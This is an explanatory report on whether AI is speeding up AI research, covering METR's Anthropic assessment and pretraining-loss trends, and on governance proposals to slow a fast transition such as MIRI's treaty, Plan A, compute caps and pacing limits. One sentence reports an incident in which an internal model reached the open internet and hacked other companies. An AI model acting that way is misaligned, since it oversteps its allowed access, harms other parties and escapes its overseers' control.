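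There is less evidence about AI's research taste. IFP, the Institute for Progress, describes an open-ended AI safety project in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days. This is impressive, but the project had a measurable score, which much research lacks. IFP also cites a simple METR forecast that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Even that much automation would not determine the speed of the remaining research, which could limit overall progress.

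### Whether progress as a whole has sped up

If automation is already accelerating AI progress, new models should be improving faster than before. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, is one way to check. IFP reports that Epoch's results showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, although Anthropic's own benchmarking put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend.

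METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined that steeper trend with access to internal data. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

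METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, which would mean that AI made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. However, most of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80% estimate.

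*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and automation must be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, adds that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

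The acceleration may not compound. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) offered another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread, after METR's assessment appeared. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the industry's best models are not improving four times as fast as they were originally. On this account, Anthropic got a one-time gain from large-scale training in reasoning, later than OpenAI did. METR also thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. A second acceleration at either company would be much better evidence of compounding.

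These findings also do little to settle the dispute about chips. Davidson takes them as evidence against the most extreme view, on which extra labor barely helps, but not against a ceiling at several times today's pace. In a production function with equal weights, a speed-up of 1.7 requires about 5.7 times as much labor at an elasticity of 0.5, 3.3 times at 0.71 and 2.9 times at 1. Nobody knows Anthropic's effective labor supply precisely enough to tell the last two cases apart, even though the speed-up is capped at 5.7 times at an elasticity of 0.71 and has no cap at 1.

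Pretraining loss has changed more sharply. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before it is trained in reasoning or conversation. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. On a logarithmic scale, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast.

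The contributor gw attributes the break to OpenAI solving old problems. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, gw argues, so its 2026 models combined two years of ordinary human research with previously unused compute. Six months at the new rate lowers loss by 0.078, which would have taken three and a half years at the old rate. A two-year backlog at the old rate would explain only a little over half of that drop, but the stall may have lowered the old rate, and larger training runs could account for the rest.

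Loss also leaves out much of what makes current models useful. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. That might explain why other measures have not changed in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR considered, in a note of December 5, why OpenAI's loss had broken from its trend while the Epoch index and another capability index, MCI, had not. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs, which affects their benchmark scores but not their loss.

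## Whether a line could hold if the transition is fast

Forecasts of a fast transition assume that nobody limits AI development. The main proposals for a line would limit chips, algorithms or the use of AI in research, which would slow the transition and give regulators longer to respond. They differ on which of these to limit and how capable AI may become before the limits apply.

### Transition time and response time

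In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence in the scenario would have arrived in 2030, two months after top-expert-level AI.

A two-month transition to superintelligence would leave a government little time to act. In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Thirty days of testing would take up half of the transition even if it began as soon as a company had top-expert-level AI. It would probably begin later, because the framework ties access to a model's release date, and a company can use a model for its own research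 without releasing it. The model might therefore have helped build a superintelligent one before officials saw it.

Other American rules have a similar gap. IFP notes that California and New York make companies publish safety frameworks that cover internal models, but require no disclosures specific to automated research. Neither state's law would have required OpenAI to disclose an incident in which an internal model reached the open internet and hacked other companies. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would require a report within 72 hours of a critical safety incident, including one involving internal use, but a gain in research ability alone might not count as an incident. The AI Incident Reporting Act, another bill, would cover internal models that show, unprompted, that they can materially speed up AI research. Officials would still have to assess each report and get the company to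 stop.

### Stopping well below AGI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would stop AI development before AI could do AI research. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and that a threshold set too high could do enormous harm. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) compares continuing AI development to driving toward a cliff in fog.

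Their treaty regulates training runs by their number of operations. Runs below 10^22 need no approval. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and anything larger is illegal. MIRI's *Summary* adds a limit of 10^23 for post-training, in which developers refine a model they have already trained. These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the maximum, and GPT-4 took more than ten times. The treaty would still let people use existing models.

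The treaty also bans clusters of more than 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen of these chips, each doing about 10^15 useful operations a second, would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, so breaking the rules with a small hidden cluster would be slow.

Better algorithms would weaken all these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after four years a legal run of 10^24 operations would achieve what took 81 times as many operations at the start. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold. The treaty therefore also restricts research, which is harder to check than chips. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so inspectors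 could interview many of them. But Scher has called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

Stopping early allows a slower response. Under the treaty, monitors can pause an approved run that alarms them. A country has five days to answer an inquiry about a suspected violation and must give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. These periods might be adequate while people do most of the research. A decision against the United States or China could take longer, because both sit on an executive council that decides by unanimous consent. The treaty does let countries act on credible evidence, first with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyber or military attacks.

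Scher and colleagues warn that limits on training are enough only until someone has trained AI that can substantially automate AI research. After that, they argue, governments must also control how people use existing models. The measurements from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that such AI may already exist. Scher and colleagues considered their treaty sufficient for the technology of late 2025, but today it would probably need the more invasive controls they hoped to avoid.

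Another argument for a low line is that a halt now is easier to recognize than a halt at expert level. To enforce a ban on new frontier training, inspectors only need to establish whether a run is taking place. If the rule permits AI up to the level of top experts, they have to measure ability, and developers can dispute every measurement. Some critics of Plan A call the present a natural "Schelling fence", an obvious stopping point that parties can agree on without arguing about where it should be. They doubt that any later point would be as obvious. MIRI's treaty has only part of this advantage, since its thresholds are lower than what existing models used and its technical body can revise them.

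### Holding AI at expert level

Plan A draws the line much higher. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains, the United States and China would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories make. They would trace existing chips through customer records and electricity use, and the AI Futures Project estimates they could find 98.5%. All these chips would go into data centers that both countries could inspect. Companies would have to publish their algorithms but not their trained models, and an international consortium would ban any algorithms it considered too dangerous.

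The two governments would then raise a shared ceiling on AI capability, stopping in the mid-2030s at the level of top human experts. AIs at that level, held in guarded data centers, would work on AI safety and other problems until about 2040. No one would build superintelligence until researchers were very confident that they could make it safe.

The paper gives several reasons not to wait longer. Arms control treaties tend to break down. New START, the last nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in 2026 after Russia suspended it. A secret project using the hidden 1.5% of chips might be able to start an intelligence explosion after somewhat more than a decade. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving, until a university's computers could train a dangerous system and inspectors could no longer find everyone able to do so.

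The paper calls a longer halt at a lower level Plan S and treats MIRI's treaty as an example. Eli Lifland, a co-author, prefers Plan A mainly because he puts the risk that an international deal dissolves or becomes badly impaired within five years at 35 to 40%, with wide uncertainty. If a deal collapsed after three years, Plan A would have produced three years of safety research from increasingly capable AIs, while Plan S would have produced much less useful work in the same time. Lifland thinks that if the risk of collapse were very low, the two plans would be close in value and Plan S might be better.

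His estimate is also a problem for Plan A, which takes ten years. At a constant rate, a 35 to 40% risk over five years becomes 58 to 64% over ten, so the deal would probably collapse before the plan was complete. Lifland guesses that better AI would help stabilize the deal, lowering the risk in later years. But a collapse in those years would also be more dangerous, because AI would already be at the level from which the default path takes two months. Plan A is better than Plan S only if the safety research done in the meantime is worth more than the lost distance.

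### The dry tinder objection

Plan A holds back software progress while the number of chips keeps growing. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. If the deal broke down, an intelligence explosion would have far more chips to run on than if there had never been a deal.

Davidson's calculation uses the AI Futures Project's figures. Computing power grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year for three years from 2030, making it about 100 times as large by 2033. It then grows at the same rate for one more year and by about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year for the next six, which multiplies it by almost 100 again by 2040. The project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an explosion about five times as fast. The table shows the effect on an explosion that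 would have taken a year in 2030. Its last column uses a factor of four instead of five, which follows from the median penalty for parallel work in Forethought's simulation.

| Year the deal breaks down | Computing power | Length of explosion, 5 times faster per tenfold | Length of explosion, 4 times faster per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 15 days | 23 days |
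| 2040 | 10,000 | 14 hours | 34 hours |

These figures assume that every part of research speeds up as chips are added. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and a few such steps could keep an explosion from finishing in hours. Even if the 2040 explosion took ten times as long as Davidson calculates, though, it would take less than six days. Under MIRI's treaty, a country has five days to answer an inquiry, so most of an explosion could happen before its reply was due.

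Published algorithms add to the problem, because a country that broke the deal could immediately use the ones the consortium had banned. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to try. Anyone who feared a rival was about to start would be tempted to start first.

How much this matters depends on what would have happened without a deal. If an unregulated explosion were almost certain to kill everyone, making it faster would do little additional harm. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, Plan A could create a new danger by removing that shortage. People who expect compute bottlenecks to slow the transition therefore have more reason to worry about dry tinder than people who already expect a fast one.

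One proposed answer is called mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put its new data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other to keep running. If one side cheated, the other would stop the messages and destroy the data centers, so cheating should gain nothing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* acknowledges that spare computing power could cause a very fast takeoff after a deal dissolved, and gives this as the reason for the arrangement. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the proposal, accepts that building so many data centers makes sense only if verification and mutual destruction are both reliable and secret projects are a serious threat.

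Davidson doubts that it would be reliable. Detection might take days, and the cheating side could copy its models and algorithms elsewhere before it lost its data centers. It could also disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips and send troops to defend the sites. If a third power such as Europe had some data centers within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, neither country could stop its project alone.

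Davidson's main worry is that neither side would carry out its threat to destroy the other's data centers if the other cheated. Fear of retaliation deters nuclear attacks, but here it would discourage enforcement. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centers and lose its own, or keep its own and join the race. Destroying both sides' data centers would also weaken China's position. In the scenario for 2040, China has more than half as much computing power as the United States, but it would have only a tenth as much if both were left with only the chips they had in storage. To prevent quick rebuilding, each side would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests that AI systems could carry out the attack without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but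 a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy.

Davidson leans toward a different order, which would cap hardware first and let software improve slowly. Governments would ban new data centers and chip factories, so less computing power would be available if the deal broke down. Software is harder to contain, because a secret project can steal an algorithm more easily than a data center. Progress through software may also be less safe, since a large model that reasons in readable text is easier to monitor than a smaller one whose reasoning people can't follow. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer overall. He favors starting with the hardware cap because governments could relax it later, while few would agree to demolish data centers they had already built. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant guessed that restricting chips could in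 many cases gain 15 to 30 years.

However, to stop a fast transition, governments would have to limit research as well as cap hardware. Forethought attributes about half of recent progress to software, so freezing the number of chips would roughly halve the pace at today's level of automation. If automated research then made software improve eight times as fast, overall progress would be several times faster than now, even with that freeze.

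### Limits on the speed of research

A government can also limit how quickly AI research moves, or how much of it AI does, without setting a maximum level of ability. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The letter does not call for companies to slow down now or specify what a future limit should measure.

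IFP would tie the limit to risk. The government and industry would decide in advance which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and at what threshold. IFP leaves the thresholds to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. If a company crossed one, officials would consider whether it should move researchers and chips into serving customers or making AI safer. Research might still go much faster than today. Making that decision would delay the response when there might be little time left.

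The AI Futures Project has suggested more definite rules. One would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. Auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety research, because a company that used the 25% to improve capabilities would have to publish the results for its competitors to use. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed a looser cap of 15% on capabilities research and roughly estimated that it would delay an intelligence explosion by a year if it began in January 2027.

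Forethought's equations give a similar result. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research. Cutting that share to 15% would leave the research with 23% of its original computing power. Progress would slow less sharply, to about 42% of its previous speed, because researchers working in parallel hinder one another. Three years' worth of progress that would have taken nine months would then take about 21 months, a delay of a year. The AI Futures Project warns that most of the delay from a constant cap would come early, while AI is less capable, rather than later, when a slowdown would matter most.

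In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress because AI's growing ability to build its successors had convinced him that safety work could not keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic would begin with 14 days. The Straits Times reported that this period could increase over time (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

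A waiting period slows a fast transition more than a slow one. If a new generation of AI takes a year to develop, a 90-day wait adds at most a quarter to that time. If a generation takes a month, the same wait could make it four times as long. The AI Futures Project, which has suggested a nine-month wait, points out that people who doubt that AI will improve itself quickly can accept a waiting period, since they expect it to have little effect.

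The total delay would be shorter than the waits added together, because companies could continue research with older models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and top-expert-level AI by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These estimates generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. If it applied only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, a company could avoid the wait by dividing a large advance into several small ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day offer inadequate because it would add at most 12 weeks even if there were six more generations of models.

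Any purely American limit also depends on the country's lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, so domestic rules could gain about a year, or longer if China also slowed down. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, and that getting them requires an international agreement.

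The SAFE AI Act, proposed in Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. The act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, which would shorten the time needed to detect a violation. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028.
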